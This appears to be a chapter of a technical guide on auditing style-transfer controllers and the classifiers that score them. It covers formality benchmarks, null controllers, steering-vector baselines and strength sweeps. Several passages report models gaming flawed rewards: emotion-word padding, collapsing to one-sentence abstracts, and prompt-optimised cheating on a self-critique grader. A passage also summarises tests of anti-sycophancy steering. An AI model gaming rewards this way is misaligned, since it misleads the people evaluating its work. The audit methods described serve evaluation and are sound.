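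A little arithmetic shows why beating people on such a score is a warning. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are truly formal, *a* the rate at which the classifier accepts formal text, and *b* the rate at which it accepts informal text as formal. Then

score = p · a + (1 − p) · b

On the references, *a* is 9.41% and *b* is 0. If those rates also held for the controller's outputs, even a perfect controller (*p* = 1) would score only 9.41%. The score is 23.13%, so the rates must have changed, and the outputs must differ from the references in some way that raises the score.

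No reader judgments support the extra 14 points, because Mireshghallah and colleagues' human raters judged fluency on other tasks, not formality. It is conceivable that the controller wrote more formally than the crowd workers, since many GYAFC rewrites are mild. But the paper notes that the controller's light edits often left emoticon-like symbols such as ":)" in place, while the baselines removed them. The median perplexity of its output was also 206, against 118 for the references.

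Sometimes a system really does outdo the references. In the supplement to their GYAFC paper, Rao and Tetreault report the reverse task, making formal sentences informal. In the family and relationships domain, human raters placed the output of a few fixed rules (write "u" for "you", drop capitals, add dots) at −1.05 on the formality scale, and the human references at −0.60. Informality is easy to overdo. An auditor who sees a controller beat the references should therefore get readers to compare the two before calling the score wrong.

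### Find out why the references fail

One place to look for a cause is the classifier's *model card*, the description published with it. The *Model Card for roberta-base-formality*, by the developer cointegrated, reports that the classifier was fine-tuned on GYAFC and has a ROC AUC of 99.20% on the GYAFC test set, meaning that a randomly chosen formal sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen informal one 99.20% of the time. The card warns against using the model on text from distant domains, but the *Mix and Match* sentences came from GYAFC itself.

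A classifier that ranks GYAFC sentences almost perfectly rejected nine in ten of GYAFC's formal references. A badly placed threshold could produce this, since AUC ignores the threshold, but altered input text seems a more likely cause. The scoring classifier labelled almost everything informal and classified 56% of the references correctly over both directions. The controller's guiding classifier got 83% of the same set right, so the references did contain usable information about their style.

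Letter case is one possible cause. The controller proposes new words with an uncased version of BERT, which converts all text to lower case. If the references were also converted before scoring, the classifier lost a cue that separates many GYAFC pairs. But Mireshghallah and colleagues followed the evaluation setup of *A Probabilistic Formulation of Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*, and the formality examples printed in that paper keep their capitals. Some of those examples have a space before the full stop, and one has "role @-@ play" for "role-play". These traces of tokenisation could also cause errors in a classifier trained on ordinary text.

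Neither explanation is established. An auditor with access to GYAFC could find out which is right in an afternoon by scoring the 510 references three times: as distributed, in lower case, and tokenised. If the acceptance rate is much higher on the original text, the preprocessing caused the problem and every score in that column needs to be recomputed.

The auditor should keep reference test results separate for each direction, because averaging the 100% and 9% results into 56% would have hidden how badly one direction failed. The auditor should also count how often a reference scores higher than the sentence it was rewritten from. In GYAFC, "formal" is relative to the source sentence, so this paired count matches the meaning of the labels more closely than a pass rate at 0.5 does.

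### Measure agreement with human ratings

A classifier that handles the references well can still misjudge machine-written text. *Evaluating the Evaluation Metrics for Style Transfer* (Briakou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) tested this in English, Brazilian Portuguese, French and Italian, with non-English sentences from *XFORMAL* (2021), a multilingual counterpart to GYAFC. On human-written sentences, the best classifier, trained only on English data, had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, out of 100) of 90 in English and Portuguese, 89 in Italian and 86 in French.

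They then ran it on the outputs of five rewriting systems per language, which people had rated for formality from −3 to +3. The classifier did well on very formal and very informal outputs but worse towards the middle of the scale, where most of the outputs were. It was also biased towards the label "formal" in languages other than English. Briakou and colleagues conclude that validating a classifier on human rewrites alone is "unrealistic and potentially misleading".

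Their review of earlier formality papers supports the same conclusion. In papers that reported both classifier scores and human ratings, the binary classifier failed 59% of the time to pick the system that people rated most formal. Only about ten papers allowed this comparison, so the percentage is rough.

The most detailed English data come from Lai and colleagues. They took 80 source sentences, 40 in each direction, and collected the outputs of eight published systems, which makes 640 outputs. Eight proficient English speakers rated how well each output fitted the target style on a scale from 0 to 100, with two raters per output. Lai and colleagues then compared the ratings with the three scorers described earlier:

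| Scorer | Correlation over 8 systems | Agreement over single outputs (τ) | Pairs ordered as the raters ordered them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on GYAFC | 0.97 | 0.42 | 71% |
| Classifier trained on older ratings, cut at +1 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 69.5% |
| Regressor trained on the older ratings | 0.93 | 0.33 | 66.5% |

The middle column gives the number of output pairs the scorer orders correctly minus the number it orders wrongly, divided by the total number of pairs. A value of 0.42 therefore means it orders 71% of pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. These scorers rank very different systems well but single sentences rather poorly, so they are less reliable for filtering individual outputs.

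Correlations over eight systems are also imprecise. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.84 to 0.99 for the correlation of 0.97, and about 0.65 to 0.99 for the correlation of 0.93. The data don't show which of the three scorers ranks systems best.

Some of the sentence-level disagreement comes from the people. The two raters' style scores correlated at only 0.52, compared with 0.86 for content preservation. If their errors are independent and of similar size, the average of two such raters has a reliability of 2(0.52) / (1 + 0.52) ≈ 0.68, and even a perfect scorer would correlate with that average at only √0.68 ≈ 0.83. The GYAFC classifier managed 0.67 on the same kind of correlation, which is much better than it looks next to a ceiling of 1. (The τ values are a different statistic, so they should not be set against the 0.52.)

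#### Close contests are harder

When Lai and colleagues kept only the few systems that people rated highest, the scorers agreed less with the raters, and the regressor's agreement fell most. Agreement also fell among the few lowest-rated systems. Part of the drop is statistical, because correlation falls when systems differ less in quality, even if the scorer's errors stay the same size. For example, a correlation of 0.97 over a varied set of systems would drop to about 0.71 over a set where the standard deviation of true quality is a quarter as large.

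Most papers face this harder case because they compare a new method with the previous best one. An auditor should compute agreement on systems about as close together as the ones in the paper. The 0.97 came from a set that included three systems whose outputs raters scored far below the rest on content, so it is weak evidence for trusting a two-point lead.

#### Classifier or regressor

The two studies give conflicting advice. Lai and colleagues recommend the most accurate classifier, but Briakou and colleagues recommend a regressor, because the best one they tested had a rank correlation with human formality ratings of 0.67 in English, 0.72 in Portuguese, 0.61 in Italian and 0.59 in French.

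The raters answered different questions, which probably explains much of the conflict. Lai's raters judged whether a sentence fitted its target style, which is close to what a classifier predicts. The other study's raters placed each sentence on a seven-point scale of formality, which is what a regressor predicts. A paper can therefore reasonably use a classifier to support a claim that more outputs are formal, but it needs a regressor to support a claim that outputs become more formal as control strength rises. The ratings used for validation should measure the same property as the claim.

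They should also come from the same kind of text. Rao and Tetreault trained a formality scorer on the older ratings. Its rank correlation with human judgements was 0.68 on held-out sentences from that set, but 0.39 and 0.38 on the two Yahoo Answers domains. Scorers trained on each Yahoo domain did better on it, at 0.56 and 0.51. A correlation published for news or email would therefore be a poor guide to a scorer's performance on forum posts, and vice versa.

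#### Why good agreement does not carry over to optimised text

A correlation averages over the outputs the raters saw, but a controller that searches for high scores will produce a different mix. The two classifiers compared earlier, one with normal errors and one with rare, large errors, would both correlate with true style at 0.71 in an agreement study with perfect raters. But when choosing from 100 candidates, the classifier with rare errors selected much worse text.

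Collecting more ratings of ordinary outputs is a slow way to find the classifier's errors. This classifier overrates 1% of texts, so a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. A sample of 640 would contain about six, and they would look like ordinary outliers. To find such errors, the auditor has to collect ratings of the controller's highest-scoring outputs.

High agreement on style does not make the ranking of systems useful, either. In the formality results of *A Probabilistic Formulation of Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*, the baseline with the best classifier accuracy, 82.4%, often produced "I do not know, but I do not know." for quite different informal inputs. The classifier was right to label that sentence formal, since it reasonably is, but the system was useless.

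### Remove the style and see what score remains

Some classifiers recognise subject matter as well as style. The auditor can measure how much subject matter affects the scores by testing the classifier on texts that keep the target class's content but have lost its style. The best recent example concerns author style, not formality.

In *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model write scientific abstracts in a given author's style. Their scorer embeds an abstract with a fine-tuned DistilBERT model and finds the three nearest abstracts in a reference collection. It then predicts the author who wrote at least two of them, or the author of the nearest one if all three have different authors. With 203 authors, random guessing would be right about 0.5% of the time.

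Before scoring any controller, Popp and colleagues ran the scorer on abstracts for which they knew both the content and the source of the style:

| Paper described | Source of the style | Attributed to the target author |
|---|---|---|
| Target author's | Target author (the real abstract) | 53.2% |
| Target author's | Fine-tuned model imitating the target author | 49.8% |
| Target author's | None (model given only an outline) | 31.0% |
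| Another author's | Fine-tuned model imitating the target author | 0.3% |
| Another author's | None | 0.0% |

In the third row, the model received a bullet-point outline and no information about the author, yet the scorer still identified the right author 31.0% of the time. Authors tend to write about their own topics, so the scorer can identify them by topic. A controller could therefore get nearly all of a 35% score without imitating the author at all, and comparing that score with the 0.5% expected by chance would greatly overstate how well it imitates.

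Popp and colleagues therefore place each result in the range between 31.0% and 53.2%:

share of the range = (score − content-only score) / (real-text score − content-only score)

Their best compromise between style and quality, a network that predicts a small set of extra weights for each author, scored 36.5%, a quarter of the way from the lower limit to the upper. That fraction is uncertain because the gain was only 11 abstracts out of 203. On a second set of authors, who were absent from the training data of both the models and the scorer, the limits were 22.9% and 41.5%, and the same method covered 46% of the range. Such fractions are comparable only between methods tested on the same set.

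The lower limit also has a weakness, because the style-free abstracts came from a language model and the real ones from people. The 22-point difference between them therefore includes anything else that distinguishes human from machine prose. Popp and colleagues concede that their controllers' gains might reflect a general shift towards human-sounding abstracts instead of a particular author's style. A wrong-author control would test this by checking whether the target author's score still rises when each abstract is generated from the right outline but with another author's examples.

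The last two rows of the table are ambiguous as a test of style without content. When the model imitated the target author while describing someone else's paper, attribution fell to chance. The scorer may be unable to recognise a style outside the author's usual topics, or the model may have failed to reproduce the style on the new topic. Scoring real abstracts by the same author on an unusual topic would distinguish between these explanations, if enough of them existed.

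To test a formality classifier, the auditor can have formal and informal documents rewritten in one neutral register and check whether the classifier still separates the two groups. If it does, the classifier is using topic or genre. This test matters most for classifiers trained on unpaired texts, because paired datasets such as GYAFC keep the content mostly the same across the formal and informal versions.

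### Change the surface and leave the wording alone

The sentences in a GYAFC pair often differ in spelling, case and punctuation. *Detecting Text Formality* (2022) describes the informal examples in GYAFC and its multilingual counterpart as full of chat abbreviations, words in capitals and missing punctuation, and the formal ones as free of these problems. Rao and Tetreault counted edits automatically over the whole GYAFC training set and found punctuation changes in 69% of pairs and capitalisation changes in 51%. A classifier can therefore label many of the sentences correctly from punctuation and capitalisation alone.

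The clearest measurement for a formality classifier comes from the model card of *roberta base formality ranker*, a later version of the classifier in the *Mix and Match* table. Its developers trained it on extra copies of the data with the case changed, the punctuation removed or a full stop added. Otherwise, according to the card, the model is "over-reliant on punctuation and capitalization". The card then gives results on the GYAFC test set as written, and again with everything in lower case and no punctuation:

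| GYAFC test text | Accuracy | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 90.9% | 0.978 |
| Lower case, no punctuation | 82.2% | 0.923 |

The error rate roughly doubles, from 9.1% to 17.8%, even though the model's training was meant to prevent this. Still, 82% accuracy from the words alone shows that the model has learned a good deal about vocabulary and phrasing. The card does not report these figures for a model trained without the altered copies, so it is unknown how much the copies helped.

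The two cards also show how benchmark scores can mislead someone choosing a classifier. The older model has the higher AUC on ordinary GYAFC text, 0.992 against 0.978, even though it wasn't trained against surface cues. The versions also differ in other ways, including the training objective and an added dataset, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training. But a classifier that relies on punctuation has an advantage on a test set where punctuation predicts the label.

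This weakness probably matters more for large language models than for older systems. *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* uses a GYAFC-trained classifier to score such models' rewrites, both from informal to formal and from formal to informal. These models usually capitalise and punctuate correctly whatever the prompt. If the classifier relies on those cues, it will pass nearly any rewrite as formal, and it may not recognise a casual rewrite as informal when the capitalisation and punctuation are correct.

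An auditor can measure the effect on a few hundred sentences of known style by making one edit at a time:

- **Case.** Put the formal and the informal sentences in lower case and check whether the formal ones still score higher. Lower-casing only the formal side is a poor test, because readers also find text without capitals less formal.
- **Final punctuation.** Add or remove the last full stop. Readers should hardly notice, so the score should hardly move.
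- **Contractions.** Expand "don't" to "do not" and nothing else. This does make a sentence slightly more formal, so the question is whether the score rises more than human ratings do. Contractions appear in 12% of the GYAFC rewrites that Rao and Tetreault inspected by hand.
- **Length.** Join two sentences that have the same label and similar scores. The result should score about the same as its parts. It will often be longer than the 25-word limit of GYAFC, as most controller outputs are.

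The model cards do not cover contractions or length, so the auditor has to measure how these affect the classifier's score. Changes in log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), are easier to compare than changes in probability, because probabilities bunch up near 1. A change from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 2.3 to the log-odds, as does a change from 0.50 to 0.91.

The average score difference between a source sentence and its human reference is a natural unit for measuring these effects. If references score 4 points of log-odds above their sources and a single full stop is worth 1 point, then adding a full stop raises the score a quarter as much as a human rewrite does. No reader would agree with that weighting, and a controller could gain the point on every sentence by adding a full stop.

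### Rescore old results with the same version

These measurements apply only to the version of the classifier that was tested, and a new version may score the same text differently. The best-known example is from toxicity research, where many papers use Perspective API, a commercial service whose owners retrain its model from time to time. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis et al., 2023) used a newer version of the service to rescore the saved outputs of all the models on HELM, a public benchmark of language models, and found that the ranking of the models changed.

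A paper can fall into this trap by copying a baseline's score from an older publication and computing only its own score afresh. The reported improvement then combines the difference between the methods with the difference between the versions:

reported gain = (new method − old method, both on the new version) + (old method on the new version − old method on the old version)

Only the first bracket is about the methods. To separate the two brackets, someone has to score the old method's outputs again, which is possible only if its developers saved them.

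Formality classifiers usually come as downloadable files, so researchers can avoid the problem by recording the exact revision. But "a RoBERTa formality classifier" in a paper could mean roberta-base-formality or roberta-base-formality-ranker, and the two were trained differently to keep them from relying on the cues that controllers change most easily. On the model card, cointegrated recommends the later model for ranking texts by degree of formality, so a researcher who follows that advice halfway through a project will change the scorer.

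If the classifier is an online service, the old version may disappear, so the auditor should keep a fixed set of texts and score it on the same day as each batch of outputs. This set can be the human references and edited sentences from the earlier tests. If their scores differ between two dates, the service has changed, and results from before and after can't be compared in the same table until someone rescores the outputs.

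## Try to raise the score without producing the style

So far the classifier has scored text that nobody optimised against it. The auditor now attacks it with *null controllers*, which are procedures too crude to count as style control, such as copying the source or returning a random formal sentence. The auditor runs each one on the controller's test set and scores its output with the same script.

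If a null controller gets 80% and the real one gets 82%, the 82% is almost no evidence that the real one works. It may still work, since two systems can reach the same score with very different texts, but showing that requires evidence other than the classifier score.

### A null controller that beat published systems

Krishna and colleagues built a null controller for formality that copies its input 40% of the time and otherwise returns a random sentence from the target style. They compared it on GYAFC with UNMT, the variational model, and STRAP, their own paraphrase-based system.

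| System | Classifier accuracy | Similarity in meaning | Fluency | Geometric mean of the three averages | Average of per-sentence products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the input | 5.2 | 80.1 | 88.4 | 33.3 | 4.2 |
| Null controller | 58.9 | 38.9 | 89.1 | 58.9 | 7.3 |
| UNMT | 78.5 | 49.1 | 52.5 | 58.7 | 20.0 |
| Variational model | 78.0 | 47.7 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 18.6 |
| STRAP | 67.7 | 72.5 | 90.4 | 76.3 | 45.5 |
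| Human references | 93.3 | 100 | 89.7 | 94.2 | 83.8 |

On the geometric mean, the null controller narrowly beats both older systems. Its copies raise the similarity score, its random sentences raise the accuracy score, and both are fluent because people wrote them. Hardly any output has all three qualities, so the null controller's score drops sharply when the three scores are multiplied for each sentence before averaging.

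Accuracy alone is even easier to inflate. The random sentences must have scored about (58.9 − 0.4 × 5.2) / 0.6 ≈ 95%, so a system that returned only such sentences would score higher than every controller in the table and the human references.

A simpler null controller, which copies the source unchanged, shows that *Mix and Match* could make text informal but not formal, even though it seemed to write formal text better than people did in the reference test. In *TinyStyler*, Horvitz, Patel and colleagues (2024) scored these copies and two settings of the system on GYAFC, using a different formality classifier. When formal was the target, the copies scored 10% and the two settings scored 12% and 8%. Human raters judged 5% of the second setting's outputs to be formal. When informal was the target, the copies scored 1% and the two settings scored 92% and 90%, and the raters agreed with the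 classifier.

### Exploits in real outputs

The following exploits all come from systems researchers built in good faith. Some fool the classifier, while others produce text that does have the target style but is useless as a rewrite.

**Inserting marker words.** Horvitz and colleagues' own system, TinyStyler, rewrites a text in the style of a few samples. Asked for informal text, it turned a line from *The Wizard of Oz* into "i think we arent in Kansas anymore tbh" and the question "is mayonnaise an instrument?" into "oh wait mayonnaise is an instrument :(". The classifier is right here, since raters judged 97% of the system's informal outputs to be informal. But the second rewrite adds a sad mood and turns the question into a statement.

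In a related task, *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to name the emotions of people in videos. The reward ignored synonyms, so it did not penalise extra words, and each one was another chance to match a correct label. The model learned to give long answers full of emotion words.

**Shortening the text** can raise the score because a shorter text has less in it that could count against the target style. TinyStyler shortened a saying about riding a bicycle to "life is like riding a bicycle so you gotta keep moving :(" and dropped the part about keeping your balance, which was the point of the comparison.

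Human ratings of formality systems suggest a similar trade-off. In *Semi-supervised Formality Style Transfer using Language Model Discriminator and Mutual Information Maximization*, Chawla and Yang (2020) compared their system with an earlier one on sentences about family and relationships. Raters judged the new system more formal (2.31 against 1.78, on the scale from −3 to +3) but slightly worse at keeping the content (5.42 against 5.64 out of 6). Chawla and Yang suggest that the two systems handle slang and idioms differently, and that the earlier one keeps the content but makes the sentences less formal.

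The most extreme case of shortening again comes from a neighbouring task. In *ACTG-ARL*, Hu, McKenna and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write biology abstracts that match eight listed attributes, such as the organism studied and the research goal. A language model extracted the attributes from each abstract, and the reward was the share that matched. The generator learned to write a single summary sentence instead of an abstract. One such sentence, about memory in fruit fly larvae, scored 8 out of 8 although it never mentions one of the attributes, the kind of sample size, so the extracting model must have guessed it. MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated texts resemble real ones as a group, fell sharply.

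**Changing the topic** to one that a style's training texts favour raises the score for that style. STRAP's Shakespearean version of a remark about classes at a place called Ray Hubbard was "They do offer a course at the house of the Dukedom." In an invented example from *The Daunting Task of Real-World Textual Style Transfer Auto-Evaluation* (Pang, 2019), a system trained on Dickens and modern fiction might turn "Oliver deemed the gathering in York a great success" into "Karl enjoyed the party in LA", because the name Oliver is itself a sign of Dickens.

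The evidence on formality is less direct. *Formality Style Transfer with Hybrid Textual Annotations* (2019) trained a system partly on a classifier's feedback, and needed an extra loss for reconstructing the input to keep that feedback from drastically changing the content.

**Repeating a phrase.** A sentiment system in *Style Transfer for Texts* (Tikhonov, Shibaev and colleagues, 2019) rewrote "no call, no nothing." as "deliciously call, deliciously community." when asked to make it positive. The repeated word is strongly positive, but the sentence is nonsense.

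**Returning a stock sentence.** The clearest formality case is the "I do not know, but I do not know." described earlier, which one baseline gave for quite different inputs. Chawla and Yang explain why such outputs occur. A model trained to maximise P(*y* | *x*), the probability of the rewrite *y* given the source *x*, tends to fall back on phrases that are common in the target style. Their remedy is to maximise

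λ log P(y | x) + (1 − λ) log P(x | y)

The second term is high only if the source can be recovered from the rewrite, which is impossible when the rewrite is a stock sentence.

### Swapping out the rejected sentences

Tikhonov and colleagues showed that a few lines of code can raise a finished system's accuracy to 100%. They worked on Yelp reviews, with sentiment as the style. Their procedure takes a batch of outputs and does the following:

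1. Run a sentiment classifier over the batch and find the outputs it rejects.
2. For each rejected output, look through the accepted outputs in the same batch for the one that shares the most wording with the rejected output's source. The measure of shared wording is BLEU, which counts matching word sequences.
3. Replace the rejected output with a copy of that sentence.

They split the rejected outputs into ten equal groups and replaced one group at a time. Accuracy rose to 100%, while overlap with the source, the usual check on content, stayed within the margin of error. Overlap with human rewrites, which should be the hardest of the three metrics to fake, also rose. All four architectures they tested showed the same pattern.

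The classifier is correct that the swapped sentences have the right sentiment, but they belong to other inputs. The overlap measures probably miss this because restaurant reviews are short and similar, so a positive sentence about one meal shares much of its wording with a positive rewrite about another. GYAFC's sentences are more varied, so the trick may work less well there.

Tikhonov and colleagues also retrained their models from scratch several times. Accuracy varied by up to 5 points and BLEU by up to 8 between runs of the same architecture. A controller that beats a null controller by 3 points in a single training run may therefore have done so by chance. The auditor should ask for several runs, or at least treat a gap this small as a tie.

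### Null controllers to run

**Copying the source** gives a baseline for every metric and exposes content measures that give high scores to unchanged text. On GYAFC's family and relationships sentences, Chawla and Yang report that unchanged sources scored 51.7 BLEU against the human references, while a published system trained by reinforcement learning scored 41.9. Pang found the same pattern on Yelp, where unchanged sentences had the highest BLEU of anything tested (31.4, against 22.5 for the best real system) but a style accuracy of 2.4%.

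**Apply surface rules.** *Low-Resource Authorship Style Transfer* (2022) includes two useful rules for imitating an author's style. One measures how often the target author writes in capitals, lower case or ordinary sentence case, then changes the source texts to match. The other does the same for contractions. Horvitz and colleagues reran these rules along with others for punctuation and emoji. On one of their three test sets, the punctuation and emoji rules scored 0.24 and 0.25 on a combined measure of style and meaning, while a pipeline built on GPT-3 scored 0.23. The two rules hardly moved the text towards the target author (0.02 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1), but they scored well on the combined measure because they left the meaning almost intact.

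The auditor can **insert marker words** from a list like the one Gu and colleagues use. They reward their model for using the 1,000 words with the highest TF-IDF at each level of a style. (TF-IDF is high for words that are common in one set of texts and rare in the others.) For formality, the auditor would compute the list from GYAFC's formal side, add stock openings such as "I would like to state that", and insert one item into an otherwise unchanged source. The auditor should choose the item using a separate set of sentences, so that the null controller doesn't get an unfair advantage from tuning on the test set.

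**Sentence swapping.** The auditor applies the procedure above to the controller's own outputs. If the same classifier picks the replacements and scores the result, accuracy will always reach 100%, so the auditor looks at the other metrics instead. If they don't fall, they don't distinguish a rewrite of the source from a rewrite of something else.

Handwritten attacks only test exploits the auditor thought of, but a language model can search for others. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) uses this approach on three tasks with flawed rewards, none of them about style. One model performs the task under a system prompt. A second model reads the prompt, the outputs and their rewards, then proposes a better prompt, which is kept if the reward rises. In one task, the first model had to criticise its own answer, and a grader gave it lower marks when it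 admitted flaws in the answer. The prompts that led to frequent cheating often described the trick in plain words.

An auditor could search for prompts using a style classifier's log-odds as the reward, then read the highest-scoring prompt. In most of their runs, Biddulph and Carroll told the second model to look for loopholes, and an auditor should do the same. The search also needs fairly few calls to the first model, since reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many.

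### Random steering vectors

Activation steering needs its own null controller, because adding almost any vector to a model's activations will change the output. The null controller tests whether the formality vector does more than an arbitrary vector added at the same strength.

The most careful test of this kind concerns sycophancy, not style. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, steered Qwen3-14B with a vector meant to stop it from agreeing with users' false claims. They built it from pairs of contrasting examples by taking the difference in activations for each pair and averaging the differences. They then compared it with 960 random vectors of three kinds:

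- **Isotropic** vectors point in a random direction in the whole activation space.
- **PCA** vectors point in a random direction within the eight dimensions along which the activations vary most.
- **Sign-randomised** vectors come from the same differences, but each one is first multiplied by +1 or −1 at random. For a formality vector, this amounts to swapping the labels "formal" and "informal" on a random half of the pairs.

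Vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Luo and colleagues therefore scaled each vector until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount, a KL divergence of about 0.1. They chose this scale without looking at the behaviour they wanted to measure.

The real vector shifted the model's preference between two answers by 4.23 on a log scale. The random vectors did as follows:

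| Random vectors (320 of each kind) | 95th percentile of the shift | Vectors that beat the real one | Cosine with the real vector of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| PCA | 3.84 | 0 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 | 25.3% |

The isotropic vectors shifted the preference by 1.12 on average, or 26.5% of the real vector's effect. A study that compared the real vector only with the unsteered model would have attributed that part of the effect to the real vector too.

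The p-value for each kind of random vector is (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1), where *B* is the number of random vectors and *k* is how many did at least as well as the real one. For the sign-randomised vectors this is 5/321, or 1.6%, which is above the 1% threshold that Luo and colleagues had set in advance. The real vector met the threshold against the other two kinds, even after a correction for three comparisons.

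All four vectors that beat the real vector had a cosine of at least 0.80 with it, so they were close copies, and the near miss does not mean that the real vector is no better than noise. If most of the differences point roughly the same way, flipping their signs at random leaves a sum that still lies largely along that line, and rescaling restores the strength lost to cancellation. This could easily happen with GYAFC, where many pairs share the same edits to capitals and full stops. An auditor who uses sign-randomised vectors should report their cosines with the real one, which can be computed without generating text.

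Beating isotropic vectors is also weaker evidence than it looks. Among all 960 vectors, those with a cosine of only about 0.3 with the real vector produced 73% of its effect on average. The real vector has an effect that arbitrary directions do not, but many other vectors would work nearly as well.

In a later test, Luo and colleagues steered models away from toxicity, which is closer to style. The vector beat all three kinds of random vector in DeepSeek-V2-Lite but not in Qwen3-14B, so passing in one model doesn't guarantee passing in another.

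For a style audit, the random vectors should steer the model while it writes, and the scoring classifier should score the text. Some of these texts may be broken, so this test can reveal a classifier that labels broken text "formal", because it will give the null controller a high score. A p-value below 5% requires at least 20 random vectors. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used five, each the same length as the real vector. Its main results barely changed from one random vector to the next, so five can be enough to estimate an average, but the smallest p-value they allow is 1/6.

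### Read the highest-scoring outputs

If the controller has found an exploit, the highest-scoring outputs are the most likely to show it. The auditor should sort the outputs by log-odds and read the top 50 next to their sources, then read another 50 chosen at random to see whether any problem is confined to the top scores.

Simple counts then show how common each problem is in the full set. Tran and colleagues use several for author style, including the ratio of output length to source length, the share of outputs more than 10% longer than the source, and word overlap with the sample of the author's writing. Their steering method also rejects any output whose ending repeats the text just before it.

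| Exploit | What to count |
|---|---|
| Marker words | How often each word or phrase occurs per 1,000 words, listing those that rose most |
| Shortening | Output length divided by source length |
| Changing the topic | Names and numbers that vanished from the source or appeared from nowhere |
| Repeating a phrase | Share of word pairs that are distinct; endings that repeat the text before them |
| Stock or swapped sentences | Exact duplicates among the outputs; the most common five-word openings |
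| Copying the source | Share of outputs identical to the source, ignoring case and punctuation |
| Copying a style sample | Longest run of words shared with the sample |

Each count needs to be compared with the same count on the human references. People also shorten sentences and use stock phrases when they write formally, so only the excess over the references is suspicious. Duplicates are the easiest to interpret, because varied sources should produce almost none. If a system had 85% accuracy before someone replaced its rejected sentences with copies of its other outputs, about 15% of its outputs will now be duplicates.

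### Does the controller really use the exploit?

A defender of the controller can fairly reply that these results show only that cheating is possible. UNMT never returned random formal sentences, and a null controller matching its score doesn't mean that UNMT got its score the same way.

That is correct, and Krishna and colleagues' own data support it. Scored sentence by sentence, UNMT got 20.0 and the variational model 18.6, against 7.3 for the null controller, so both systems were doing something the null controller was not. But human judges accepted only 22.7% of UNMT's outputs and 24.0% of the variational model's as paraphrases of their sources, a failure the geometric mean had not revealed. The null controller therefore showed how little these systems' scores proved, even though it was a poor model of how they worked.

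An auditor can test whether a controller depends on an exploit by removing the exploit and scoring again. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model delete the description of the trick from the optimised prompts. The flawed reward fell, cheating became rarer, and a stricter measure of true performance rose. An auditor can do the same for a controller that works by prompting.

For other controllers, the auditor can edit the outputs. Suppose the classifier accepts 90 of a controller's 100 informal rewrites, but only 55 after the auditor deletes every "tbh" and ":(" that was not in the source. Suppose also that the same deletions reduce the count for the human references from 95 to 92. Then 35 of the controller's passes depend on those markers, compared with 3 of the references'. The markers may still be legitimate, since "tbh" is informal. Only readers can decide whether the text would have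 been informal enough without them.

Sometimes a model scores almost as well without the exploit. Lian and colleagues retrained their emotion model with penalties for long answers. One penalty multiplied the reward by the number of correct labels divided by the number of words given, so 12 words for a clip with 3 labels earned a quarter of the reward. All three penalties stopped the padding, and the test score fell by less than a point, from 68.4 to between 67.6 and 68.1. Hu and colleagues got rid of the one-sentence abstracts by mixing ordinary training on full-length examples into the reinforcement learning, and the new model matched attributes about as well as the model that wrote one-sentence abstracts.

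If every attack fails, the classifier may still have weaknesses that a more extensive search would find. A controller trained over thousands of steps has tried far more texts against the classifier than an auditor with a word list, so the auditor should report how many attacks they tried and how long they searched.

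## Raise the control strength and track content and fluency

Papers usually report a controller at a single control strength, often the one that gave the best score. The auditor should also run it at weaker and stronger settings. This shows how much content and fluency the text loses for each gain in style score, and how close the reported setting is to the point where the text breaks down.

### Run the sweep

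1. Choose six to ten strengths, including zero and at least two above the reported setting. If the controller can run in reverse, as a steering vector can, include negative strengths too.
2. Generate text from the same few hundred prompts or source texts at every strength, and change nothing else.
3. Score each output for style, content preservation, fluency, length and repetition. Keep broken outputs in the data, because removing them would hide the collapse.
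4. Plot all five measures against strength, with the values for the human references as horizontal lines.

Krishna and colleagues published what amounts to a small sweep on formality. Their system, STRAP, can pick each next word by nucleus sampling, which draws from the smallest set of likely words whose probabilities add up to *p*. Raising *p* makes the output more varied. It isn't a control strength in the usual sense, but it trades style against everything else in the same way:

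| *p* | Style accuracy | Similarity in meaning | Fluency | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always the likeliest word) | 67.7 | 72.5 | 90.4 | 45.5 |
| 0.6 | 70.7 | 69.9 | 88.5 | 44.5 |
| 0.9 | 76.8 | 62.9 | 77.4 | 38.3 |

If we measured only style accuracy, we would choose *p* = 0.9 and report a gain of 9 points. But at that setting, similarity drops by about 10 points and fluency by about 13. The joint score also drops; it combines all three measures for each sentence, as explained below. When people judged meaning and fluency, the joint score dropped even more, from 41.3 at *p* = 0 to 28.0 at *p* = 0.9.

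### Proxy and gold curves

Such plots usually follow *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. Human ratings at every point of a curve would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" models on most of those labels, optimised answers against a proxy, and scored the results with both models. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell.

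For best-of-*n* selection, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score therefore peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back at its starting value at *d* = α/β, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose this formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested it up to *n* = 60,000.

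KL divergence was a poor scale for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model than best-of-*n* did for a similar gain, but the two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score. Control strengths are also a poor scale, since a multiplier of 2 on a steering vector isn't comparable to a weight of 2 on a classifier term. To compare two controllers, the auditor should plot content preservation against style score, with one point per strength, and see which preserves more content at the same style score.

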